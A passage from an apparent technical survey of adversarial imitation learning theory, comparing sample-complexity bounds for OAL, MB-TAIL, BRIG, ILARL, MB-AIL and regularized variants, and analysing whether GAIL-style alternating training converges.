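The algorithm in that test, online apprenticeship learning (OAL), is close to GAIL's loop with a cost table instead of a classifier. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and update the estimated transition probabilities.
2. Working backwards from the last step, estimate the long-run cost Q of each action under the current costs, minus the exploration bonus.
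3. Multiply each action's probability by exp(−ηQ), where η is a step size, and renormalise.
4. Raise the cost of pairs that the learner visits more often than the demonstrations do, lower the cost of pairs it visits less often, and clip all costs to the range from 0 to 1.

Let d^k be the learner's occupancy measure in round k, c_k the costs in that round and d̂ the estimate from the demonstrations. Write ⟨c, d⟩ for the expected total cost. For any true cost c, the learner's total shortfall is then

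Σ_k ⟨c, d^k − d^E⟩ = Σ_k ⟨c_k, d^k − d^E⟩ + Σ_k ⟨c − c_k, d^k − d̂⟩ + Σ_k ⟨c − c_k, d̂ − d^E⟩.

The first sum on the right is the policy's regret against the expert under the observed costs, and the second is the regret of the cost updates against the true cost. Both grow only as √K. The last sum comes entirely from the error in d̂, so it grows in proportion to K however well the learner explores.

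The final policy picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode, which turns total regret into an average. With high probability and up to logarithms, its imitation gap is at most of order

√(H⁴|S|²|A|/K) + √(H³|S||A|/N).

The terms are equal when K = H|S|N. With 100 states and 1,000 steps, the bound improves little after about 100,000 episodes per demonstration.

Later papers give different figures for the number of demonstrations required. The theorem implies N of order H³|S||A|/ε², and *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) restates it in that form. Xu and colleagues (2021) list H²|S|/ε² instead, as does *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions* (Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher, 2024). The theorem does not state this smaller figure, but a sharper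 analysis of the same algorithm gives it for a deterministic expert, by replacing the theorem's estimate of the last sum with the H√(|S|/N) bound from the analysis with known dynamics.

The experiment with bonuses used a fixed number of episodes, and the regret fell and then levelled off as the number of demonstrations, N, grew. The remaining regret should come from the interaction term in Shani and colleagues' bound. They attribute it to the second term, but that term vanishes as N grows.

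### Exploring first and imitating afterwards

MB-TAIL, by Xu and colleagues (2021), separates exploration from imitation. The learner first collects episodes without any reward, using a method designed only to learn an accurate transition model. It then runs TAIL, the algorithm for known dynamics, inside that model. The exploration must be reward-free because the adversary generates many rewards, and the model must support planning under all of them.

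For deterministic experts, MB-TAIL needs on the order of H^1.5|S|/ε demonstrations and H³|S|²|A|/ε² episodes of interaction. The demonstration requirement is the same as for TAIL with known dynamics. Li and colleagues write in their text that the number of episodes scales as 1/ε, but their table gives 1/ε², which agrees with the original paper.

These worst-case bounds are very large. For 100 states, 4 actions, 1,000 steps per episode and a gap of 10 (1% of the largest return), the interaction bounds are 4 × 10¹⁴ episodes for OAL and 4 × 10¹¹ for MB-TAIL, ignoring constants and logarithms.

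### Linear models of large environments

Tabular bounds grow with the number of states, so they are not useful for a problem with millions of states. Under two linear models, the bounds depend instead on the number of features, d.

In a linear mixture model, the transition probability is P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a, s′) · θ, where φ is known and the learner estimates the d weights in θ. For example, the real environment might be an unknown blend of d known simulators. Liu and colleagues analyse OGAP, an optimistic algorithm for this model that later papers call OGAIL. Its total regret is of order H²d^1.5√K + KH^1.5d/√N.

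In a linear MDP, P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′), where the features φ are known and μ is not. The function μ can be enormous, but the learner never has to estimate it. If rewards are linear in φ too, the action values of every policy are also linear in φ, so d numbers per step describe them. Viano and colleagues (2024) estimate these values by least squares and subtract the bonus

b(s, a) = β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)), with Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ over past visits,

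from the estimated cost. In a tabular problem with one feature per state-action pair, this is β/√(n + 1) after n visits. With shared features, a visit to one pair also lowers the bonus of similar pairs.

PPIL, an earlier algorithm for discounted linear MDPs, avoided bonuses by assuming that every policy it produces excites all feature directions. In the tabular case, this means that every policy takes every action in every state with some minimum frequency, so any deterministic policy violates the assumption when there is more than one action.

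Viano and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption. Their episodic algorithm, BRIG, updates the cost first and then has the policy respond greedily to it. This order matters because a greedy policy that moves first can have high regret. For example, with one state and two actions, such a policy picks the action with the lower total cost so far. An adversary can then assign a cost of 1 to that action and 0 to the other. The policy incurs a cost of 1 every round, while the better fixed action averages at most ½ per round. If the policy sees the cost first, it picks the lower-cost action and has no regret. With unknown dynamics, BRIG's regret against the expert still grows only as √K, and the algorithm needs on the order of H⁴d³/ε² episodes.

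In the discounted setting, the proof fails with greedy responses because the value estimates can change too much between iterations. The discounted algorithm, ILARL, instead holds each policy fixed for a batch of samples and then changes it slightly. Its average gap shrinks only as K^(−1/4), so the number of interactions it needs grows as 1/ε⁴.

Viano and colleagues tested ILARL on a continuous gridworld with an expert that acted at random half the time. With one demonstration, every method that interacted with the environment, including GAIL, outperformed behavioral cloning. With two demonstrations, only ILARL and an older method called REIRL did. ILARL matched the expert and needed the fewest episodes in both cases.

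Where interaction is too dangerous or expensive, a fixed dataset of non-expert episodes can take its place. Liu and colleagues then replace optimism with pessimism, so the bonus becomes a penalty on state-action pairs that the dataset rarely covers. The learner avoids uncertain actions because it can't test them. If the N₂ non-expert episodes cover the environment well, the gap is of order H²d/√K + H²d^1.5/√N₂ + H^1.5d/√N, where K now counts rounds of computation.

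### Rates on one reward scale

For general function classes, the bounds depend on two kinds of complexity. The first is the logarithm of the class's size (or of its covering number, if the class is infinite), which measures how much data it takes to tell its members apart. The second is the eluder dimension, which measures how long the learner can keep encountering state-action pairs that it can't predict from earlier data. It is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which, at each new pair, two functions in the class that nearly agree on all earlier pairs can still differ. For linear functions of d features, it is about d.

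The eluder dimension and the logarithm of the number of candidate models can differ widely. If exactly one of 1,000 doors leads outside, there are 1,000 candidate models, and the logarithm is only 6.9. But any unopened door could still be the one that leads outside, so the eluder dimension is about 1,000, and the learner may have to open nearly all the doors.

The table gives the order of N and K for a gap of ε, omitting constants and logarithms, when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. 𝒫, R and 𝒬 are the classes of transition models, rewards and action values. OPT-AIL, a 2024 algorithm by Tian Xu and colleagues, combines reward updates with optimistic value learning. Its row follows the account by Li and colleagues. In that row, d_G is a generalized eluder coefficient, which limits how badly a value function that fits past episodes can mispredict new ones.

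| Algorithm | Environment | Demonstrations N | Interaction K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAL (Shani and colleagues) | Tabular | H³\|S\|\|A\|/ε² | H⁴\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² |
| MB-TAIL (Xu and colleagues) | Tabular, deterministic expert | H^1.5\|S\|/ε | H³\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² |
| OGAIL (Liu and colleagues) | Linear mixture | H³d²/ε² | H⁴d³/ε² |
| BRIG (Viano and colleagues) | Linear, episodic | H²d/ε² | H⁴d³/ε² |
| ILARL (Viano and colleagues) | Linear, discounted | d/((1−γ)²ε²) | d³/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴) |
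| OPT-AIL | General classes | H² log\|R\|/ε² | H⁴ d_G log(\|R\|\|𝒬\|)/ε² |
| MB-AIL (Li and colleagues) | General classes, same dynamics at every step | H² log\|R\|/ε² | H²(d_E log\|𝒫\| + log\|R\|)/ε² |

ILARL's K counts sampled state-action pairs, and the other rows count episodes. The entries for MB-AIL assume the largest possible variance of the return.

A tabular problem is a special case of a linear MDP, with d = |S||A|. In this case, BRIG's interaction bound grows as |S|³|A|³, compared with |S|²|A| for OAL. Bounds for linear MDPs are better only when a few features describe a large environment.

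Part of MB-AIL's apparent improvement from H⁴ to H² comes from assuming that the dynamics are the same at every step. If they change from step to step, one can treat the step number as part of the state. In a tabular problem, this multiplies both d_E and log|𝒫| by about H, which raises H² back to H⁴.

### MB-AIL

MB-AIL, short for model-based adversarial imitation learning, starts from a uniformly random policy. Li and colleagues give it a class of rewards, a class of transition models and a class of policies, and assume that the true reward and dynamics belong to their classes. Each round works as follows:

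1. Run the current policy for one episode and add it to the data.
2. Score each candidate reward by its total on this episode minus its average total on the demonstrations.
3. Pick the next reward with a no-regret algorithm, which favours rewards with low scores over all rounds so far but avoids abrupt changes.
4. Keep every transition model whose log-likelihood on all episodes is within β of the best model's.
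5. Among the remaining models and all policies, pick the pair with the highest return under the current reward.

Step 5 makes the learner optimistic. If the chosen model is too optimistic, the policy goes where the model is wrong, and the new data lower that model's likelihood. Suppose a jump succeeds with probability 0.5, but another candidate model gives it probability 0.9. With K = 1,000 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the theory uses β = 7 log(2K/δ), or about 74. Each jump lowers the wrong model's relative log-likelihood by 0.51 on average, so the learner stays optimistic about jumping for about 145 jumps.

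The main theorem caps the whole return at 1. Let σ_E² be the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in R, and σ² the largest variance for any policy the planner can produce. With high probability and up to logarithms, the imitation gap is at most of order

√(σ_E² log|R| / N) + log|R|/N + √(σ²(d_E log|𝒫| + log|R|) / K) + (d_E log|𝒫| + log|R|)/K + 1/√K.

The learner uses the demonstrations only to estimate the expert's expected return under each reward. The average of N independent returns has an error of about √(σ_E²/N), and requiring accuracy for all rewards at once adds the factor log|R|. The error does not depend on the size of the policy class. If R contains only the true reward, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning and the learner needs no demonstrations.

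In a fully deterministic system, σ and σ_E are zero, and the demonstration part of the bound falls to log|R|/N. The interaction part still shrinks only as 1/√K, rather than 1/K, because of the no-regret reward updates.

MB-AIL's variance σ_E² includes randomness in both the expert's actions and the environment's transitions, while the variance in the cloning bound of Foster and colleagues includes only the randomness in the expert's actions. If an expert always jumps and the jump succeeds half the time, the variance is zero for cloning and 0.25 for MB-AIL. Cloning's error then shrinks as 1/N, while MB-AIL's bound shrinks as 1/√N. Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial imitation suits problems with a small, structured reward class, while cloning suits simple deterministic experts in environments with very random dynamics.

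### What the interaction lower bound rules out

Li and colleagues also construct a family of problems in which the first step decides everything. The agent's action has two parts. One part affects the chance of falling into a failure state, through a hidden vector of signs that describes the dynamics. The other affects the reward, through a second hidden vector. Afterwards, the agent stays where it is. Any algorithm that reaches a gap of ε with probability at least ½ on all these problems needs, up to constants,

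N ≥ σ²/ε² and K ≥ σ² (log|𝒫|)² exp(−N) / ε².

The expert's actions depend on the hidden dynamics as well as the hidden reward, so demonstrations can replace interaction, at a rate given by the factor exp(−N). For σ² = 0.1, ε = 0.005 and a dynamics vector of 49 signs, the bound on K would be 4.6 million episodes without this factor. Ten demonstrations reduce it to about 210, and 20 reduce it to less than one.

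Li and colleagues describe MB-AIL as minimax optimal in its use of interaction when demonstrations are scarce. Together, the two lower bounds make this regime narrow. In the example, the condition on N requires about 4,000 demonstrations, and with that many, the condition on K imposes no constraint. In general, if N is at least of order σ²/ε², the lower bound on K is at most of order (log|𝒫|)², however small ε is. The theorem therefore does not show that a learner with enough demonstrations to succeed also needs 1/ε² episodes. MB-AIL's upper bound on demonstrations exceeds the lower bound by a factor of log|R|.

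The experiments used 64 demonstrations per task and three random seeds. The last two columns give the approximate number of environment steps each method took to reach its best performance.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Steps, OPT-AIL | Steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
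| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

GAIL's low score on the humanoid does not contradict Ho and Ermon's report that it matched their expert there. Shani and colleagues saw a similar drop and point out that Ho and Ermon used more demonstrations and more interaction for that task than for their other tasks.

Li and colleagues tested whether rewards are simpler to represent than policies by shrinking each network separately. Halving the width of the reward network lowered the score from 4,170 to 4,110. Reducing the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer lowered it to 705. This fits their argument that log|R| is usually smaller than log|Π|, where Π is the policy class. But a small policy network may also be harder to train.

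### Dually Regularized AIL

All the general bounds above contain a term of order 1/√K. The 1/K + 1/N bound of Zhou and colleagues, mentioned earlier, avoids it by changing the objective. Their algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL, penalises both players. For rewards between −1 and 1, the adversary maximises and the policy minimises

L(π, r) = J_r(π_E) − J_r(π) − (α/2) Σ_h [ω E_{d^E}[r_h²] + (1 − ω) E_{d^π}[r_h²]].

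J_r(π) is the expected return of π minus τ times its KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, summed over the states it visits. The weight α sets the strength of the reward penalty, and τ sets the strength of the policy penalty. The parameter ω, between 0 and 1, determines how the quadratic penalty is split between the expert's visits and the learner's. With a uniform reference policy, the KL penalty becomes GAIL's entropy bonus, up to a constant. A policy learned by behavioral cloning is another natural choice of reference.

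**Policy update.** The quadratic penalty depends on where the learner goes, so the policy receives the adjusted reward r + (α(1 − ω)/2)r². Working back from the last step, the algorithm fits action values to all past transitions by least squares. It recomputes the targets each round because the reward has changed. It then adds an exploration bonus, clips the result to get Q, and sets

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

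The learner then runs this policy for one episode.

A mirror descent step updates the reward, raising it on the demonstrated pairs and lowering it on the pairs from the latest episode. A quadratic term keeps the new reward close to the old one, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the demonstrations and in all episodes so far. This term grows with the number of rounds, so the steps shrink roughly as 1/k in round k.

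The faster rate comes from curvature in both the policy and reward objectives. Without the KL penalty, an error of size e in the action values can cause a loss proportional to e. With the penalty, the policy varies smoothly with the values, and the loss is proportional to e²/τ. After n visits to a state-action pair, e is of order 1/√n. Over 10,000 visits, the errors 1/√n add up to about 199, while their squares 1/n add up to about 9.8. For the reward, the quadratic penalty cancels most of the sampling error in both the demonstrations and the episodes. The algorithm reuses the same demonstrations in every round, so the current reward depends on them, and the proof accounts for this dependence.

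The resulting theorem bounds the regularized saddle-point gap

max over r of L(π̄, r) − min over π of L(π, r̄),

where π̄ is the random mixture of the K policies and r̄ is the average reward. This is the gap that shrinks as 1/K + 1/N when α, τ and ω are fixed.

A small regularized gap does not imply a small imitation gap. In a one-step problem with two actions and a uniform reference, let α = τ = 1 and ω = ½. The adjusted rewards of the two actions can differ by at most 2, so the game's solution gives each action a probability of at most 0.88. If the expert always takes the same action, the learner deviates from it at least 12% of the time. GAIL's entropy bonus causes the same kind of bias.

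The size of the bias follows from the definition of L. Suppose the regularized gap is at most ε, and let κ be the expert's total KL divergence from the reference policy over an episode. The smallest value of L(π, r̄) is at most L(π_E, r̄), which is at most zero, so L(π̄, r) ≤ ε for every r. The quadratic penalty is never more than αH/2. Hence, for every reward in the class,

V_r(π_E) − V_r(π̄) ≤ ε + τκ + αH/2.

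To make the last two terms order ε, the learner must choose α of order ε/H and τ of order ε/κ. The number of demonstrations the theorem requires is proportional to H log|R|/(αε) for small α, so it becomes proportional to H² log|R|/ε². The policy part of the interaction requirement is proportional to H⁵/(τε), so it becomes proportional to H⁵κ/ε². The fast rates therefore do not carry over to the ordinary imitation gap, which is consistent with the 1/ε² lower bounds that Zhou and colleagues cite for unregularized imitation. A reference policy close to the expert makes κ small and allows a stronger KL penalty, but it does not reduce the bias from α.

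### Demonstrations without actions

Some demonstrations, such as videos, show states but not actions. The usual form of cloning is then impossible, but a learner that interacts with the environment can still look for actions that reproduce the expert's sequence of states. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Wen Sun and colleagues, 2019) gave an early guarantee for this setting.

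In 2025, Antoine Moulin and colleagues studied state-only imitation in discounted linear MDPs. According to Li and colleagues, their algorithm needs on the order of W²/((1−γ)²ε²) demonstrations, where W bounds the size of the rewards, and d³/((1−γ)^4.5 ε²) units of interaction. The dependence on ε is better than ILARL's 1/ε⁴, even though ILARL also uses the expert's actions. A lower bound matches the demonstration requirement, but the lower bound for interaction is d/((1−γ)²ε²), which leaves a gap in both d and the effective horizon. The interaction bound has no factor like exp(−N), because without recorded actions, even a learner that knows the expert's states perfectly does not know which action leads from one to the next.

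### Which algorithms can be run as analysed

OAL and MB-TAIL need only counts, tables and backward recursions, and both have been run on small tabular problems. BRIG and ILARL need least-squares fits with d × d matrices, which take little computation if good features are available. The gridworld experiments used ILARL in this form.

For larger problems, Shani and colleagues built a neural version of OAL. It replaces the tabular updates and their bonuses with a standard deep reinforcement learning method, and it penalises large costs and steep gradients instead of projecting exactly onto the allowed costs. It matched or outperformed GAIL on simulated control tasks with ten demonstrations, but the regret bound does not apply to it.

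The algorithms for general function classes require computations with no known efficient method in the general case. Step 5 of MB-AIL searches jointly over all policies and all plausible transition models. Li and colleagues suggest approximating this search with an ensemble of learned models. For each state-action pair, Dually Regularized AIL must compute the largest disagreement between any two value functions that fit the past data about equally well. For linear functions, this is roughly the bonus that BRIG uses, but for neural networks there is no practical way to compute it exactly.

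## Whether alternating training converges

The earlier bounds mostly assume that the learner solves or nearly solves the imitation game. GAIL instead alternates small updates to the reward and the policy. If the game is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed, the average of all the policies provably converges to a solution, but this guarantee doesn't cover the last policy. Proofs for neural networks need further assumptions or establish weaker results.

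### Two no-regret players

Let L(π, r) = V_r(π_E) − V_r(π) be the learner's shortfall under reward r. Because returns are weighted sums of rewards, L is linear in both the learner's occupancy measure and the reward. The valid occupancy measures form a convex set, and we assume the reward class R is convex too.

In round k, the learner plays π_k and the adversary plays r_k. As in the analysis of online apprenticeship learning, the two players' regrets, Reg_π and Reg_r, bound the total shortfall. Without sampling error, every reward r in the class satisfies

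(1/K) Σ L(π_k, r) ≤ (Reg_π + Reg_r)/K.

If both regrets grow as √K, the average shortfall shrinks as 1/√K. For this bound, the learner's regret only has to be measured against the expert. If the learner's regret against the best fixed policy also grows as √K, the average policy and the average reward form an approximate saddle point, with an error that also shrinks as 1/√K.

The model for this argument is Syed and Schapire's apprenticeship game, in which the adversary spreads its weight over d features. In each round, the learner finds the best policy for the current weights. The adversary then multiplies each weight by exp(−η × the learner's lead over the expert on that feature) and rescales, which moves weight to features where the learner lags. As in BRIG, the learner has no regret because it moves second. If each feature lies between 0 and 1 at every step, the standard analysis of multiplicative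 weights bounds the adversary's regret by H√(2K log d). The average shortfall is then at most

H√(2 log d / K).

It falls to 1% of the horizon after about 46,000 rounds with 10 features and after about 138,000 with 1,000 features. Each round requires a full reinforcement learning run. Online apprenticeship learning replaces that run with a single multiplicative policy update.

### The average policy and the last one

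The average policy is again run by choosing one of the K policies at random for each episode. A single policy with the same occupancy measure also exists, but averaging the K networks' action probabilities or weights does not generally produce it.

The last policy can be much worse than the average. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Imitating an expert that chooses each of two actions with probability ½ has the same structure. Let p be the learner's probability of action 1, and let the adversary assign reward w to action 1 and 0 to action 2, with w between −1 and 1. The learner's shortfall is (½ − p)w, and the only solution is p = ½ and w = 0.

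Suppose that in each round the learner adds 0.1w to p, and the adversary then adds 0.1(½ − p) to w. Starting from p = 0.9 and w = 0 gives these values.

| Round | Current p | Average p so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.733 | 0.837 |
| 30 | 0.107 | 0.519 |
| 100 | 0.154 | 0.478 |
| 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.498 |

The current policy swings between about 0.1 and 0.9 every 63 rounds and never settles. Its average converges because changes in w add up in proportion to the learner's deviations from ½. The sum of those deviations is 10 times the change in w, and w stays within about 0.4 of zero, so the average deviation over K rounds is at most about 4/K. If both players update simultaneously, using the previous round's values, the swings grow by about 0.5% per round until they reach the limits on p and w.

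A learner that stopped at round 30 and kept its current policy would take action 1 with probability 0.107. If the true reward for that action is 1, the learner's expected reward would be 0.107, compared with 0.5 for the expert.

### Stationary points with neural networks

With neural networks, the occupancy measure is nonlinear in the policy's parameters, and the reward is nonlinear in its own. The game is then generally neither convex in the policy's parameters nor concave in the reward's, so a gradient method can stall far from a solution. Suppose a policy takes action 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ω)), where ω is its only parameter. At ω = −10, the probability and its derivative with respect to ω are both about 0.00005. The learner's gradient is therefore almost zero even if the expert takes action 1 nine times in ten.

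Chen and colleagues, who also proved the earlier generalization bound for dependent demonstrations, show that alternating training converges to a stationary point, where the gradients are zero. The policy can be any sufficiently smooth network, but the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, with bounded weights and a quadratic penalty on them. The total squared size of the gradients falls below ε within O(1/ε) rounds. Each round averages on the order of 1/ε sampled gradients, up to logarithmic factors, so training needs about 1/ε² sampled gradients in total.

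The theorem applies to the best round so far, which may not be the last. It requires the policy's step size to be small relative to the reward's and every policy the learner tries to settle quickly into a steady pattern of state visits. Even then, the stationary point may be as poor as the one in the example. In the paper's experiments on Acrobot, MountainCar and Hopper, taking ten reward steps per round performed about as well as taking one.

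### Settings with global convergence

In *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019) found a case in which the policies converge without averaging. They study linear-quadratic control, where the state x and action u are vectors, the next state is Ax + Bu, and the cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The best policy has the form u = −Fx for some matrix F, and the adversary chooses Q and R. In one dimension with A = B = Q = R = 1, the state shrinks to zero only if F is between 0 and 2, and the best F is about 0.618.

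The total cost is not convex in F, but its gradient is zero only at the optimal policy, so the learner cannot get stuck at any other policy. Alternating single gradient steps converge to a unique saddle point, and the squared gradient falls below ε within order 1/ε rounds. Under a further regularity condition, the distance to the saddle point eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round.

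The proof assumes exact gradients, an initial policy that keeps the system stable, and an expert that is optimal for some cost in the class. If the adversary's step size is too large relative to the learner's, the learner's costs can grow without limit, and if it is too small, the convergence argument fails.

The theorem also requires a strongly convex penalty on the cost function, which generally moves the saddle point away from the expert. If the learner copied the expert exactly, the two would have equal costs under every cost function, so the adversary would pick the one with the smallest penalty. Exact copying would then be a saddle point only if the expert were optimal for that cost function. Cai and colleagues show that the saddle point recovers the expert's policy when the penalty is zero, but the convergence theorem excludes that case.

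*When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) covers finite decision processes with general dynamics. The reward may be nonlinear in its parameters, provided the game's objective is strongly concave in them. In each round, an inner loop brings the reward close to its best response, and the policy then takes one step. The inner loop matters because several policy gradient methods that reach a global optimum for a fixed reward can fail to do so when the reward keeps changing.

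The table gives the rates for different policy updates after K rounds. The last column omits constants and logarithms and sets γ = 0.99, so the largest possible return is 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

| Policy update | Error after K rounds | Samples for error ε | Rounds for an error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient, Frank-Wolfe | 1/((1−γ)³√K) | 1/ε⁴ | 10¹² |
| Natural gradient | 1/((1−γ)²√K) | 1/ε⁴ | 10⁸ |
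| Trust region | 1/((1−γ)²√K) | 1/ε³ | 10⁸ |
| Trust region, regularized return | 1/((1−γ)³K) | 1/ε² | 10⁶ |

The first three methods listed in the table's first and third rows work directly on a table of action probabilities, while natural gradient also works with smooth nonlinear policies.

Strong concavity is the hardest condition to meet. Guan and colleagues point out that a strongly convex penalty ψ on the reward parameters can ensure it. With a reward network, however, the penalty must outweigh the network's curvature, whose effect on the return can be of order 1/(1−γ). The error in the table is for the penalised game, and the imitation gap can exceed it by up to the largest value of ψ. A penalty strong enough to guarantee convergence can therefore make the bound on the gap too loose to be useful.

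In 2020, Yufeng Zhang and colleagues proved that alternating training approaches a neighbourhood of the global optimum when neural networks represent both the reward and the policy. The training alternates gradient steps on the reward with natural gradient steps on the policy, and the size of the neighbourhood depends on how well the networks can represent the functions involved. According to Guan and colleagues, the result covers very wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their parameters, and a type of linear decision process that may have infinitely many features. The analysis assumes independent samples.

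### Oscillation near the expert's policy

In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) study whether training would stay at a solution, rather than whether it finds one. They model GAIL as a continuous flow in which the discriminator's output and the policy's action probabilities follow their gradients. In the desired state, the policy equals the expert's and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. With an entropy bonus, the policy's gradient is generally not zero in this state, so training drifts away from it. This is consistent with the bias calculated earlier from GAIL's exact minimiser.

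The entropy bonus cannot explain all of GAIL's instability, because most of Ho and Ermon's experiments did not use it. The speeds of the two players also matter, as the fair-coin expert shows. With no entropy bonus, let q = p − ½ be the learner's error, and let u be the discriminator's output for action 1 minus its output for action 2. Close to the desired state, GAIL's gradient flow is approximately

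du/dt = −(4 + k)u + 4q, dq/dt = −m·u.

Here m sets the policy's speed relative to the discriminator's, and k is the strength of an optional discriminator penalty, (k/2)(D − ½)². The term −4u comes from the curvature of GAIL's logarithmic loss. Matching pennies has no such term, so its cycles never die out.

With k = 0 and m = 1, errors decay roughly as e^(−2t) without oscillating. If the policy is ten times as fast (m = 10), they decay at the same rate but oscillate about once per unit of time. Adding a penalty of k = 10 then stops the oscillation, and the slowest part of the error decays as e^(−4t). With m = 1, the same penalty slows convergence to about e^(−0.3t), because it weakens the signal to a policy that was already stable.

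Luo and colleagues propose this penalty as one of two controllers; the other acts on the policy. They prove that training with both converges if it starts close enough to the desired state. The proof covers a simplified "one-step" system with a fixed distribution over states. That system does not force the action probabilities to sum to 1, so at the desired state they would all rise even without an entropy bonus. The policy controller has to cancel this rise as well.

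The policy controller requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner doesn't have, so the practical algorithm, C-GAIL, keeps only the discriminator penalty. Luo and colleagues state that C-GAIL has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting.

The penalty nevertheless worked well in simulation. Adding it to discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), a variant of GAIL that reuses old data, made training converge about five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah, and reduced the range of oscillation on Ant to about a tenth. These experiments used four demonstrations and five random seeds. In a separate test on Ant, adding the penalty to the original GAIL raised the average return from 2,087 to 2,411, compared with 2,408 for the expert, and reduced the standard deviation from 187 to 21.

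### Reusing data from earlier policies

Each reward update needs an estimate of the current policy's occupancy measure, so an on-policy method must run new episodes every round. Off-policy methods such as DAC also reuse episodes from earlier policies. The adversary then responds to a mixture of old and new behaviour, which changes the game being solved.

*Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) proves that the change is harmless if the old policies are recent enough. Its algorithm updates the policy with a multiplicative step, which changes the action probabilities in any state by an amount of order |A|/√K. A policy from M rounds ago therefore differs from the current one by at most about M|A|/√K, and their occupancy measures at any step differ by at most H times that amount. If M grows more slowly than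 √K, the mismatch vanishes as training gets longer.

For a fixed M and B new episodes per round, the total regret is, up to logarithms, at most of order

√(H⁴|S|²|A|K) + √(H²|S||A|K) + (M−1)√(H⁴|A|²K) + √(H³|S||A|K/(BM)).

The first two terms come from the policy and reward updates. The third comes from using outdated data, and the last is the sampling error, which falls because there are M times as many episodes. Balancing the last two gives an M of order (|S|/(H|A|B))^(1/3). The analysis assumes unlimited expert data and, in its main form, a tabular reward.

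The bound shows that training still converges with reuse, but it is weak evidence that reuse speeds up training overall. The policy term is larger than the sampling error by a factor of √(H|S|BM), so reducing the sampling error barely changes the total.

Reusing data helped more in experiments than the formula predicts. In empty grid rooms with sides of 3, 5 and 9 cells, reusing data from 32 policies matched the expert after about 1,000 interactions. The on-policy version needed 10,000 in the smallest room and more in the others. With five actions and a horizon three times the room's side, the formula gives M below 1 for all three rooms, ignoring constants, which would mean no reuse. However, it correctly predicts that larger rooms favour more reuse. On three simulated locomotion tasks with neural networks, every tested amount of reuse outperformed the on-policy version, though the best amount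 varied. Chen and colleagues (2024) note that reusing data from all K policies also works in practice, a case their theorem does not cover.

### Starting from a cloned policy and reward

Behavioural cloning supplies a reasonable first policy without any interaction, which could shorten adversarial training. In several experiments, however, the cloned policy got worse early in training, and most of the advantage disappeared. Xu and colleagues (2026) try to explain this decline by separating the effects of the initial policy from those of the initial reward.

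In the algorithm they analyse, the policy takes a multiplicative step with step size η in each round, and the adversary then finds the exact best reward against the new policy. The output is the average policy. Let κ be the KL divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the initial policy's, summed over an expert episode. The imitation gap is at most

(1/K)·[V(π_E) − V(π₁) − (V_{r₁}(π_E) − V_{r₁}(π₁))] + κ/(ηK) + ηH³/2 + 2H√(2|S||A| log(H/δ)/N).

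The first term is the reward error, which involves only the first reward, r₁, because every later reward is a best response and leaves the adversary with no regret on the demonstrations. The next two terms come from the regret of the policy updates, and the best step size reduces their sum to √(2κH³/K). For a uniformly random initial policy, κ is at most H log|A|. For an initial policy trained by behavioral cloning, κ is of order |S||A|H/N, up to logarithmic factors.

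Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward error is the bottleneck once cloning has reduced the policy error. Their bound doesn't support this when rewards are between 0 and 1, because the reward error is then at most 2H/K. With 100 states, 4 actions, 1,000 steps, a million demonstrations and a million rounds, cloning lowers the policy term from about 1,700 to 28 if we ignore constants and logarithms in κ, while a random initial reward adds at most 0.002.

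A slower adversary may explain the experiments better. In the analysed algorithm, the random initial reward affects only one policy update. A reward network trained by small gradient steps stays close to its random starting point for longer, and during that time it can move the cloned policy away from the expert.

The proposed remedy, CoPT-AIL, initialises both the policy and the reward from one behavioural cloning run. It trains a cloned policy π_BC and sets the initial reward to log π_BC(a | s), stored as a separate network. For a soft-optimal expert, the log of the expert's policy is a shaped version of the true reward, so it gives the same difference in return between any two policies. The reward error therefore depends only on how closely the clone's action probabilities match the expert's. It equals 1/K times the sum of two KL divergences, one over the states the expert visits and one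 over the states the clone visits.

Up to logarithms, the theorem bounds this error by a term of order

C|S||A|H²/(KN),

where C is the largest ratio between the clone's and the expert's probabilities of being in any state at any step. In the example above, this is 0.0004C, which improves on 0.002 only if C is below 5. C can be far larger. Consider the earlier path on which one wrong action is permanent, with 100 steps and two actions. A soft-optimal expert leaves the path at the first step with probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. The proof uses a smoothed clone that gives every action some probability, and with 100 demonstrations this clone leaves with probability of about 0.01, so C is about 10¹². The actual error is much smaller than the bound in this case, because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio.

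Xu and colleagues find that their result improves on the bound for online apprenticeship learning once N exceeds a multiple of C·H√(|S||A|/K). Part of this improvement comes from solving for the best reward in every round, which the older algorithm does not do, rather than from pretraining. Their analysis also assumes exact action values, so it does not account for exploration.

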